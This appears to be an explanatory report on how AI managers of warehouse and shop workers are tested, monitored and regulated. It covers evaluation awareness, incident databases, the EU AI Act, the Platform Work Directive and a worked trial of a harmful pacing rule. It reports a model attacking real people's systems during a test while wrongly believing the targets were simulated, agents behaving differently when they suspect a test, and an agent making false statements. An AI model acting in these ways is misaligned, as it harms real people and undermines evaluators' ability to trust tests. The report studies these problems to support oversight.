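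An employer therefore can't correct a test result by subtracting a fixed amount. An agent that takes the May request for a test of helpfulness may approve it, while one that takes it for a test of labour law may refuse. Testers can, however, separate the runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test from those in which it doesn't. Suppose the reasoning mentions a test in 240 of 300 runs, and the agent approves the month without rest in three of those and in nine of the other 60. The overall approval rate is 4%, but it is 15% when the agent doesn't mention a test. The second figure may be the better guide to real use, though the two sets of requests could differ in other ways and an agent may suspect a test without writing it down. AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

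Bad behaviour in a test deserves attention even if the model thinks the test is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's systems during a cyber-security test. In replications, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For a scheduling agent, seven approvals in 21 runs are a reason to add a limit, whether or not the agent believed the employee was real. The 14 refusals are weaker evidence that it would refuse a real employee.

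Testers can also make the situation more realistic by using real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past conversations with identifying details removed, keeps everything up to a certain point and has the new model write the next reply. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92% of the time, according to The Decoder, but that figure doesn't measure how well it predicted the size of the change.

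An employer could do the same with old scheduling requests, provided workers had agreed to this use of their messages. It would soon learn whether a new version approved more seven-day weeks than the old one. But the method works best for a single reply. If the new version refuses a shift that the old one granted, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits, and nobody knows what the worker would have written instead.

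### When to repeat them

EU-OSHA's study took more than two and a half years from commission to publication. In that time, an AI manager updated quarterly would have gone through about ten versions. Large studies can identify broad subjects for regulators and researchers, but an employer needs something it can repeat within days. The employer could keep one STPA table for each AI manager and revise the affected rows when the software gains a new power. It could also rerun the same set of requests before every update.

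A report from a worker is another reason to repeat the exercise. If a picker reports receiving an instruction while on a ladder, the team can consider whether instructions would also be dangerous on forklifts, on stairs and at road crossings, and then test whether the software sends them there. This may reveal similar hazards before anyone is hurt.

Each item on the list should have a date and the name of someone responsible for checking it once the system is in use. Some items will become leading indicators, and others will become questions in a symptom survey. The date will help show later whether a harm was unforeseen.

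An empty list of concerns, or 300 refusals in a row, doesn't show what hours people are actually working. A rerun can show that a new version of the agent approves 12 consecutive days of work. To find out whether anyone is working such a stretch, and how it affects them, the employer has to look at the real rotas and ask the workers.

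## How deployed AI systems are monitored now

Developers and employers often keep monitoring an AI system after they deploy it. They mostly check whether the software is accurate, available, secure and lawful. These checks can reveal harm to workers only if someone connects what the software did with what happened to the people it managed.

### Where a worker's back pain would fit

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues surveyed the field for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency (report NIST AI 800-4, March 2026). They held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They then sorted the participants' comments and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The warehouse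 examples in the table are added here for illustration.

| Category | What it measures | Example from a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Whether the software sends pickers to the right shelf |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | How often headsets lose their connection |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether pickers understand the instructions |
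| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Whether an outsider could change the targets |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Whether rotas include the legal rest periods |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects downstream | Whether faster targets are spreading through an industry |

Back pain has no obvious place in this table, so an employer could monitor all six categories without ever asking whether any worker was in pain. Rao and colleagues limit their survey to the AI system and its "immediate interacting components", which leaves out broader social and economic trends. A picker who takes orders through a headset interacts with the system, so back pain could come under human factors. But the guiding question for that category is whether the system is transparent and of high quality, and a clear, correct instruction to lift a heavy box would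 pass. The question for large-scale impacts, whether the system promotes human flourishing, comes closer, but few people would look there for one worker's back pain.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. One participant asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" NIST's *New Report*, a short summary of the survey, lists feedback loops between people and AI among the under-researched topics. Amazon workers' tricks for raising their scan rates could start such a loop.

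Information about a deployed system comes mainly from three sources, and each gives only a partial view of what happens to workers.

| Source | Who sees it | When it would show a picker's sore shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | The employer and the AI developer, usually different parts | If the picker mentions it to the software |
| Incident databases | Anyone | If a journalist reports it or somebody submits it |
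| Mandatory reports | Regulators, and seldom the public | If it meets a legal definition and a company links it to the software |

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should connect data on how people use models and applications with data on incidents and impacts. In the picker's case, the developer may know which model was running and the employer knows the work rate, but perhaps only a clinic knows about the shoulder.

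### Usage logs

A usage log records what people typed, what the system answered and which actions it took. Developers commonly check this traffic in stages. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes fast filters that screen messages for content that breaks the provider's policies, slower programs that examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of combined logs that look for problems both have missed. A message telling a worker to pick 120 items an hour breaks no content policy, so the filters would let it through.

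Some developers also study what people use their models for without reading individual conversations. In Clio, a tool from Anthropic, a language model summarises each conversation without identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model names each group, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Rao and colleagues quote Clio's developers on the "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". Larger groups protect privacy better but can hide a small cluster of complaints.

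The trade-off is worse for workers than for ordinary chatbot users. Suppose analysts can see only topics raised from at least 100 customer accounts. If a retailer runs its AI manager through one account, 3,000 of its workers could complain about getting instructions while on ladders and still count as one account. Lowering the threshold would help, but would somewhat weaken confidentiality.

Employers see more of the context and can use their logs to answer precise questions about an agent's decisions. LobsterBlog describes Andon Labs' research on four months of decisions by Luna and by Mona, an agent at the company's café in Stockholm. The two agents approved every time-off request, including seven made with less than 48 hours' notice that left the store closed. Records like these show how accommodating the agents were, but they don't measure workers' fatigue.

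Automated monitoring misses many faults even in software. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share would probably be higher for strain injuries, which leave fewer traces in logs than server failures do. Sidhu and colleagues add that companies may be unable to detect some diffuse harms unless the people affected report them.

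### What the OECD recorded about Andon Market

Public incident databases are meant to catch harms that companies miss or don't disclose. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news articles and labels its summaries as AI-generated. Both depend heavily on the press, and one participant in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring was "so dependent on news coverage".

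The OECD monitor has at least two entries on Andon Market. The first, which lists three articles from 11 April 2026, covers Luna's false statements, its monitoring of staff and its attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. It lists harm to rights, finances and reputation. The second, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store*, covers the dismissal. It names workers among those affected, but the only harm it lists is economic. Its explanation mentions the shop's losses but does not count the employee's lost job as a harm.

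Neither entry mentions the month without a day off. The first draws on articles published before that month began. The second concerns a dismissal that became public in August, when LobsterBlog was also describing the May rota. The monitor has a separate label for hazards, meaning potential dangers, which would have suited an approval that people reversed. A search of the two entries for physical or psychological harm would find nothing.

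A database built from news reports also reproduces their disagreements. The OECD's first entry says Luna runs on models from Anthropic and Google, but The Next Web names only Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web reports that Luna gave the late employee progressive warnings for months, but according to LobsterBlog, the two agents forgave all 27 late arrivals without a warning. The second OECD entry says the AI fired the employee, although people prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal.

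The episode would also be hard to classify because it is unclear whether the May rota was legal. LobsterBlog says that approving it broke California labour law. But according to National Law Review, the state's Supreme Court left open whether an employer breaks the law when people who work all seven days of a week average less than one rest day in seven over a month. Whoever classified the episode would have to settle that question before recording a breach of labour rights.

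Press-based databases are better suited to events with a date and a clear outcome. For example, OECD's *Chinese Court Rules AI-Driven Dismissal Unlawful* (2026) records that a Hangzhou court ruled in favour of an employee whose job AI had replaced. Back pain that builds over a year gives a journalist much less to report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic or diffuse ones.

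### Counting incidents without knowing the exposure

The number of incidents involving AI managers in a database could double in a year because the software became more dangerous, because it managed twice as many people, or because journalists became more interested in it. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst needs a denominator, such as the number of hours people worked under AI managers, and some idea of how reporting has changed. The proportional reporting ratio doesn't need a denominator, but it can't show how large a risk is.

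Two research groups published work in 2026 that uses methods from public health, where officials often have to act on incomplete case counts. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to place each type of incident in one of six phases: no recorded cases, rare, expanding rapidly without effective controls, endemic (persistently common) without effective controls, endemic with effective controls, or made rare by controls.

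The method starts with reports from the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. It first corrects for the delay between an event and its report, then adjusts for exposure and media attention. For fraud using deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio, the model has roughly this form:

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + underlying risk + effect of media attention

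Under the model, if exposure doubles and nothing else changes, the expected number of incidents also doubles. A larger increase suggests that the risk itself has risen, unless media attention explains the excess.

Abraham and colleagues ran their main test on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report collisions and records how many miles the cars drive themselves. They found 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025, with 565 media reports. They fitted a statistical model that assigned each month to one of six hidden states, and compared the series based on news reports with the mandatory collision reports. Incidents involving self-driving cars went through cycles of crisis and recovery, while deepfake fraud shifted to a new level and stayed there.

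Abraham and colleagues conclude that models like theirs are inadequate on their own for judging risk. They argue that experts who know the technology can use the models' results to decide which phase a harm has reached, even though nobody can calculate the exact risk. Caution is warranted because the database contained no self-driving incidents in 57% of the 128 months studied, leaving about 55 months with incidents from which to distinguish six states. The measure of exposure for deepfakes is weaker still. It relies on how many programmers had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which is very different from measuring attempted fraud.

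An expert panel could apply the six phases to AI managers, but a lack of recorded cases would be very weak evidence that no harm had occurred. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database, even though crashes happen in public at a known moment. In that time, an AI manager updated every quarter would have moved to a newer version. The panel would also need to word its conclusions carefully. A post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as a default business model, and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

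Mengesha and colleagues use a simpler method that compares two periods. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For an AI manager, the analyst might ask, "In each quarter, how many warehouse pickers working at a pace set by software develop shoulder pain on three or more days a week?" The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately and classifies the trend.

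| | Harm per exposed person rising | Harm per exposed person falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

Suppose software sets the pace for 10,000 pickers in one quarter and 500 develop shoulder pain. In the next quarter, it sets the pace for 15,000 and 900 develop shoulder pain. The problem is escalating because more workers are exposed and the share in pain has risen from 5% to 6%.

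As with injury rates, under-reporting distorts the trend only if the reporting rate changes. If half of the affected pickers reported their pain in the first quarter and only 35% did in the second, the analyst would see 250 cases and then 315. The recorded share would fall from 2.5% to 2.1%, and the same problem would appear under "mitigating".

Analysts can also misjudge how many workers are exposed to these systems. Eurofound estimates that 10% of EU workers have automated schedules, while the Joint Research Centre estimates 24%. An analyst who used the first figure for one year and the second for the next would conclude that exposure had risen to 2.4 times its earlier level. Even if cases of exhaustion had risen by half, the rate per exposed worker would seem to have fallen by more than a third. Repeating the same survey would avoid much of this problem.

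Mengesha and colleagues rank evidence in four tiers: direct measurement, combinations of indirect measures, expert estimates, and abstention when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The analyst can also attach an uncertainty to each estimate and run simulations to see how often the answer falls in each category. As a rule of thumb, a change should be at least as large as its uncertainty to be classified. If exposure could be wrong by a factor of two in either year, a 30% rise in strain injuries would be unclassifiable. Reporting it that way is still better than treating missing data as a sign of safety.

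Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two fully matching entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025. Those 12 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six of the entries concerned individual people, so nearly all the estimated cases came from the other six, which included reports of safety tests and an entry based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase from two cases to at least 10,000 may therefore mainly reflect organisations publishing more information. A single disclosure by a large employer about strain injuries could change the count for AI managers just as abruptly.

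### Do companies find their own incidents?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined whether reports of real incidents showed signs of the safeguards expected after deployment. They narrowed 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams, misinformation and copyright disputes, among others. A program then searched the reports for keywords and other details suggesting compliance with nine provisions from two EU laws and a voluntary NIST framework.

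In 77.1% of the incidents, the program found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 of the EU's AI Act. Among the incidents serious enough for Article 73, which requires companies to notify the authorities, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%, through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest. In 57.5% of incidents, someone withdrew or suspended the system, but mostly in reaction to harm.

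These figures do not measure how often companies broke the law, because the database covers incidents worldwide and much of the period came before the AI Act. News reports may also leave out monitoring that took place. Companies probably find and fix some problems before the public hears of them, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, so the true share of incidents detected internally could be well above 5%.

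The most striking result is that 87.5% of incidents that companies found themselves showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may contribute to better compliance, though they accept that well-run companies may simply do more monitoring and comply better. This result also needs the most caution, because the researchers counted how an incident came to light as one of the signs of compliance. Companies that detected their own incidents were therefore likely to score well.

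Near misses are even less likely to reach a database. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. The AI Incident Database accepts cases of "near harm", but somebody has to know that a case is worth submitting. Pilots get protection for reporting to NASA's aviation scheme, but a manager who cancels a month of shifts that an AI approved gains nothing by telling other employers.

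### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies many AI systems that manage workers as high-risk. These include systems that decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor workers' performance, or allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. A program that allocates tasks only by distance and does not monitor anyone may fall outside this list, even if it gives some workers too much lifting.

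Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

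The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the rules for high-risk employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so Articles 72 and 73 have little practical effect on AI managers yet. Systems already in use when the rules take effect will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and regulators may disagree about whether a quarterly update, or a new target in a settings file, is a significant change.

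Once the duties apply, their value will depend on who provides the software. A company that builds its own AI manager is both provider and employer, so it can compare its logs with its injury records. An outside supplier may know how accurately its program assigns shifts but not learn that workers have back pain unless a customer reports it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Article 72 sets no method for analysing the data. It also does not specifically require providers to survey workers about pain. Employers have separate duties to evaluate and correct the systems they use.

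Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under Article 55. If an agent such as Mona injured someone in Stockholm, the developer of the model behind it could have to report the injury, provided the developer found out about it.

US state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York will allow 72 hours. These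 duties apply to a handful of frontier developers, not to ordinary suppliers of scheduling software.

### Would a slow rise in strain injuries count?

Suppose the company with 100 warehouses raises its picking target at every site, and injuries go up by 30%. If each site previously had 25 injuries a year, that means 750 more a year in total, most of them sore shoulders, wrists and backs. The table compares this harm with Luna's approval of the May rota under the main definitions, most of which Sidhu and colleagues quote.

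| Definition | 750 additional strain injuries | The May rota, approved and then reversed |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes, as harm to health | Not as an incident if no breach or harm occurred, but possibly as a hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if somebody alleges that AI was involved | Yes, as a near harm |
| AIAAIC, another public database | Probably not, because it requires a "sudden" event | Probably not, because there was no crisis or loss |
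| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Only the worst cases, if someone links them to the software | Probably not, because people reversed it |
| SB 53 and RAISE, "critical safety incident" | No | No |

The Californian definition excludes the strain injuries even though they are bodily injuries. Nobody has stolen the model or lost control of it, since the AI manager is doing what the company asked. The injuries also don't count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because they build up over a year in 100 buildings. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

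The EU definition is wider because it includes harm that a system causes indirectly, but harm to a person's health must be "serious", a word the AI Act does not define. EU rules for clinical studies of medical devices count a hospital stay, permanent impairment and chronic disease as serious. By that standard, a torn shoulder tendon that needed an operation might qualify, but most of the 750 injuries would not, and regulators could not count several minor injuries together as a serious one.

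The provider would also need to find at least a reasonable likelihood that the AI manager had caused the injury. With a 30% higher risk, only about 23% of the injuries would be due to the faster pace, so a provider could fairly conclude that the software was probably not to blame for each of the year's 3,250 injuries. Because the duty to report applies to individual incidents, a link that shows up only in groups can go unreported.

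Under the AI Act, a serious incident can also be a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees workers weekly rest and limits on working hours. If Mona scheduled someone in Stockholm for 31 days in a row and the person worked them, the provider might have to report it once the rules applied, even if nobody was hurt. The Charter also guarantees working conditions that respect workers' health, so a regulator might argue that a dangerous picking target breaches it too. That would be harder to prove, because EU law sets a minimum for weekly rest but no maximum number of items picked per hour.

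Even a regulator who accepted the strain injuries as serious would still have to decide how to count them. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems whether harm by one system to many people in many places is one incident or hundreds. For the warehouses, counting one incident for each change of target would be more useful, because the report would then identify the setting the company could reverse.

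## From a signal to a changed system

Suppose five pickers tell a safety officer that their hands go numb at night. All five work the late shift, where the AI manager has recently begun closing the gaps between tasks whenever the warehouse falls behind on orders. The numbness may be unrelated to this rule, and the officer may have no power to change it. The case and its numbers are invented, but an investigator would follow the same steps.

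### From five reports to a rate

The officer starts by checking the reports. A nurse's note and a message to the safety committee may describe the same picker, so five reports could be about three people. The officer also asks each picker when the numbness began, since the rule can't have caused symptoms that started before the rule took effect. The company should stop deleting logs from those weeks, because the later steps depend on them.

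The officer then writes a provisional case definition, such as "numbness or tingling in a hand on at least three nights in a week, in someone who picked for at least 20 hours that week". The definition should leave out the late shift and the new rule, because otherwise every case would have the suspected exposure by definition, and comparing the two shifts would reveal nothing. The officer can tighten the definition later, for instance by requiring an abnormal result on a nerve test.

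To look for more cases, the officer asks the same questions of every picker on both shifts, including agency workers and people who have left since the rule began. An officer who asked only the late shift would find cases only there.

Suppose the survey finds 18 cases of numbness on the late shift and 6 on the early shift. To compare the shifts, the officer also needs to know how many pickers work each one. If each has 120 pickers, the rates are 15% and 5%, so numbness is three times as common on the late shift. But late-shift pickers may be older, handle heavier goods or have second jobs, so the officer still has to test whether the rule is the cause.

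### Why software is easier to test than a chemical

Workers at the Goodrich plant in Kentucky breathed vinyl chloride for years before anyone connected it with their cancers, and nobody could undo the exposure. A company that suspects a pacing rule is harming workers can switch it off within minutes, and its logs may show exactly who worked under the rule and when.

A staggered rollout lets a company test a change while introducing it. The company chooses at random which sites get the new rule each week, then compares them with the sites still waiting. If harm appears, it can stop the rollout before the rule reaches the remaining sites. Amazon's Soteria analysts suggested something similar in October 2020, when the company appeared to be considering a cut in unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the team predicted that the cut would raise injury reports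 by 25%, and offered to measure the effect if Amazon tried it at a few sites first. The committee does not know whether Amazon made the cut.

When a rule is already in use everywhere, the company can switch it off at some sites and compare them with the rest.

An engineer can test a rule without affecting any workers by replaying logged decisions. The engineer runs the records of past shifts through the software twice, once with the rule on and once with it off, and compares the instructions. If pickers average 4 seconds between tasks with the rule and 11 without it, the rule has removed most of their short rests. If the gaps are the same either way, the officer can start looking for another cause right away.

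A replay can't show how the lost rest affects a picker's hands. Like a replayed conversation, it also becomes less reliable the longer it runs, because different instructions would have sent the picker somewhere else. With a language-model agent, the engineer has to run each replay several times, using the exact version of the agent and the information it had at the time. Switching off a rule may not fully restore the old conditions if the software has since learned new targets from the faster work.

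### Pausing the rule at 20 warehouses

Suppose the company uses the rule at 40 warehouses, each with 100 late-shift pickers. It chooses 20 warehouses at random, pauses the rule there for six weeks, and surveys pickers at all 40 before the pause and at the end of it. The table shows the share of pickers who meet the case definition.

| | Before | End of the six weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule paused (20 sites) | 12.0% | 8.0% | −4.0 points |
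| Rule still on (20 sites) | 11.5% | 10.5% | −1.0 point |

effect of the pause = −4.0 − (−1.0) = −3.0 percentage points

Numbness fell by four points at the paused sites, but one point of that probably had another cause, such as fewer orders, because numbness also fell where the rule stayed on. An analyst who looked only at the paused sites would credit the pause with all four points. The remaining three points amount to about 60 fewer affected pickers among the 2,000 at the paused sites.

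Pickers at one site share a building and a manager, so the analyst should compare 40 sites rather than treat 4,000 pickers as independent. If the standard deviation of the change across sites is about four points, the 95% confidence interval is a fall of 0.4 to 5.6 points. The pause probably helped, but its effect could be small.

Several other things could distort the result:

- **Diverted orders.** If the company sends work from the paused sites to the others, pickers at the other sites get busier and the pause looks better than it is.
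- **Choice of sites.** If managers pause the rule where complaints are highest, numbness will often fall there anyway, because part of an unusually bad month is chance. Random selection prevents this.
- **Other changes.** If the paused sites also get longer breaks or new scanners during the six weeks, the effects will be hard to separate, as they were at Amazon in 2020.
- **Resignations.** If the worst-affected pickers leave, the share with numb hands falls without anyone recovering. The survey should follow the same people, including leavers.
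- **Expectations.** Pickers who know about the pause may feel better or answer more hopefully. The officer can also ask about something the rule shouldn't affect, such as toothache. If toothache falls just as much, the answers have probably changed more than the hands have.
- **Slow recovery.** Damaged nerves may need longer than six weeks to heal, so the trial could underestimate the harm.

### Keeping people exposed in order to learn

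The trial leaves 2,000 pickers working under a rule that their employer suspects is hurting them. The argument for accepting this is that a company that pauses the rule everywhere may never learn whether the rule caused the harm. If the real cause is a new scanner, pickers will keep using it. Companies also routinely change pacing rules without measuring the effects, which exposes all their workers to any harm without anyone learning from it.

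The objection is that pickers, unlike patients who volunteer for a drug trial, need the wages and can't easily refuse. The employer also gets most of the benefit of the faster work. Medical researchers generally want real uncertainty about which treatment is better before they assign people at random, and an employer who has seen a threefold difference between shifts can hardly claim to be that uncertain.

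A sensible compromise is to test by removing the suspected hazard and to randomise only the order in which sites get relief. The company could pause the rule at 20 sites now and at the other 20 six weeks later. It should tell the pickers what it is testing, let anyone with symptoms move to other work without losing pay, and agree in advance on a result that would end the comparison early. Somebody outside the operations department should watch the figures. The company shouldn't switch the rule back on just to see whether the numbness returns.

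None of this would justify a trial if workers were collapsing in the heat. The company would have to stop using the rule everywhere and learn what it could from old logs and replays.

If a change is delayed for a test, the test should also be able to answer the question that justifies the delay. According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon's Elderwand team planned to judge its small trial of enforced breaks by how much it disrupted operations, workers and customers. Pickers continued to exceed the proposed limit in the meantime.

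### What it costs to be wrong

The officer could ask for a temporary cap on pace before any trial begins. Suppose the new rule operates only in the last two hours of the late shift, and the cap limits pickers to 110 items an hour instead of 120 during those hours for six weeks. The 120 pickers would work 7,200 capped hours and pick 72,000 fewer items. Picking those items at 110 an hour would take about 655 extra hours and cost roughly $20,000 at $30 an hour.

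If the rule is the cause, it accounts for 12 of the 18 late-shift cases, the number above the early shift's rate of 5%. Suppose six more weeks of exposure would leave three people with lasting nerve damage, at a cost of $50,000 each in treatment, lost pay and pain. Waiting would then cost $150,000. The cap is worthwhile if:

probability that the rule is the cause × $150,000 > $20,000

The threshold is about 13%. If the officer thinks there is a 30% chance that the rule is the cause, the expected cost of a missed harm is $45,000 (30% of $150,000) and the expected cost of a false alarm is $14,000 (70% of $20,000). The cap is the better choice even though the officer thinks the rule is probably not the cause.

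A permanent change needs stronger evidence. Suppose the company could instead rebuild its picking stations for $1 million. At the same rate of injury, a full year of harm would cost $1.3 million, so counting only the first year, the rebuild would be justified only if the suspicion were at least 77% likely to be right. The company could lift the cap after six weeks, but it couldn't recover the $1 million if the suspicion proved wrong. It therefore makes sense to cap the pace first and use the time to find out whether the rebuild is necessary.

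These thresholds depend on guesses. If the cap prevents only half the harm, the threshold rises to 27%. Data from the warehouse where the problem was first noticed may also overstate the rule's effect, because unusual clusters attract attention. If the true effect is three percentage points, as in the 40-site trial, rather than ten, the same calculation gives about $45,000 of harm and a threshold of 44%.

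Weak signals may not justify even a cheap cap. If only one in 20 alarms from the charts of missed breaks turns out to be real, the officer should talk to a few workers before slowing anyone down. A cap can also harm workers. If the same pickers made up the lost output through overtime, each would work about five and a half extra hours over the six weeks. If they earn bonuses for speed, the company should replace any bonus pay they lose because of the cap.

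The employer pays for the cap but not for all of the injuries. If it expects to bear only $30,000 of the $150,000, its own threshold is 67%. A manager considering only the company's costs could reasonably decide to wait, and three pickers could still lose feeling in their hands.

### Writing the harm into the specification

If the trial supports the pickers' suspicion, the company has to make sure that the next update doesn't bring the problem back. It needs a requirement specific enough to test, unlike "avoid hand injuries". The requirement might say that pickers must get at least eight seconds between tasks on average in every half-hour, that no catch-up rule may override this, and that the company will survey pickers about their hands every month. Engineers can then replay old shifts through each new version of the system and reject any version that breaks the eight-second limit.

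Hand numbness and its case definition also go on the watch list. Other sites and the software's supplier should receive the same entry. The officer repeats the survey after the fix, because a plausible remedy can fail. According to an internal Amazon document quoted by the Senate HELP Committee, hourly 30-second prompts to stretch or breathe had shown no reduction in recordable musculoskeletal disorders. By 2021 Amazon had approved the prompts for more than 450 sites.

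### Who can change the system

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to correct it. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. They also divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. In a warehouse, a shift manager might cancel a single instruction, an engineer might redesign the rule behind it after studying weeks of data, and a compliance officer might require a change to meet the law. A shift manager who can only cancel instructions one at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern across 40 sites.

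Amazon's Soteria analysts had the data but lacked the authority to act on it. The Senate HELP Committee interprets the case as Amazon choosing output over safety. It notes that the Core AI group's review, which Amazon now cites, came two years after leadership rejected the Soteria team's first recommendations.

Amazon says that Core AI exposed flaws in Soteria's methods, and that the company pursued other ways of reducing injuries. In 2023, for example, it approved a trial of safety meetings for recent hires every two weeks instead of every four. Amazon concluded that the meetings reduced musculoskeletal disorders. The committee called the change superficial, and workers told it that nobody could meet the required rate using the movements in the training videos.

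Amazon was entitled to check an expensive finding, and its criticism of the evidence may be right. But Core AI also recommended halting the proposed trial of slower shelves, and Amazon halted it. A trial is the best way to settle a disagreement between two teams about what old data mean, so doubts about Soteria's analysis were a reason to run one. The committee's account also has weaknesses, since its staff saw too few internal documents to establish everything Amazon's leaders were thinking.

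Other people can put pressure on an employer, but few of them can change a setting quickly.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Change the setting the same day | Pays for slower work but only for part of the harm |
| Vendor | Correct the rule for every customer | May never hear about the injuries |
| Safety committee or representative | Ask for information, object and, in some countries, halt dangerous work | Usually has no control over the software |
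| Inspector | Order a correction and propose a fine | Has to prove a hazard, and the employer can appeal |
| Court | Order a change or award damages | Often takes years |

In Sweden, a safety representative can stop work that poses an immediate and serious danger to life or health, pending an inspector's decision. That power would help if an AI manager sent people into extreme heat, but probably not if their work made their hands go numb over several months.

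US inspectors have recommended fewer repetitions and more breaks at several Amazon warehouses. OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation was just over $16,000 when the Senate committee reported in 2024, and its proposed penalties for more than 50 Amazon violations over two years totaled less than $300,000. By contrast, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. A fine of that size can get a company's attention, but it concerned how Uber made decisions about drivers' accounts, not whether its software had injured anyone.

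### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, turns several of these steps into legal duties for companies that manage people through apps. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how decisions made or supported by its automated systems affect the people who work through it, and must involve workers' representatives. Staff who oversee the systems must have authority to override decisions, and the Directive protects them from dismissal for doing their job. If an evaluation finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps, which may include changing the system or ending its use.

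A separate article requires platforms to assess the risk of accidents and of psychosocial and ergonomic harm from their automated systems, and to introduce protective measures. Platforms may not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. These duties cover only people with an employment relationship, which makes another part of the Directive important. Under that part, the law presumes that someone is an employee if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

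Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can ask for a human review of significant decisions, and the platform must normally answer within two weeks. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated systems or make substantial changes to them. Consultation on changes matters because software updated every quarter could go through eight versions between evaluations held every two years.

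The Directive would do little for the pickers with numb hands, because an ordinary warehouse that employs its own staff is not a platform. All but four EU countries also missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing it into national law, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

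Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had called on the federal government to produce one (Bronowicka and Kocher, *Employees without Employers*, 2026). The European Commission can begin proceedings against late countries with a letter of formal notice. When it sent such letters over other directives in September, it gave governments two months to respond (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice can eventually impose fines, and last year it fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers. Until Germany passes a national law, a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce the new duties against a private platform, because the directive binds only governments.

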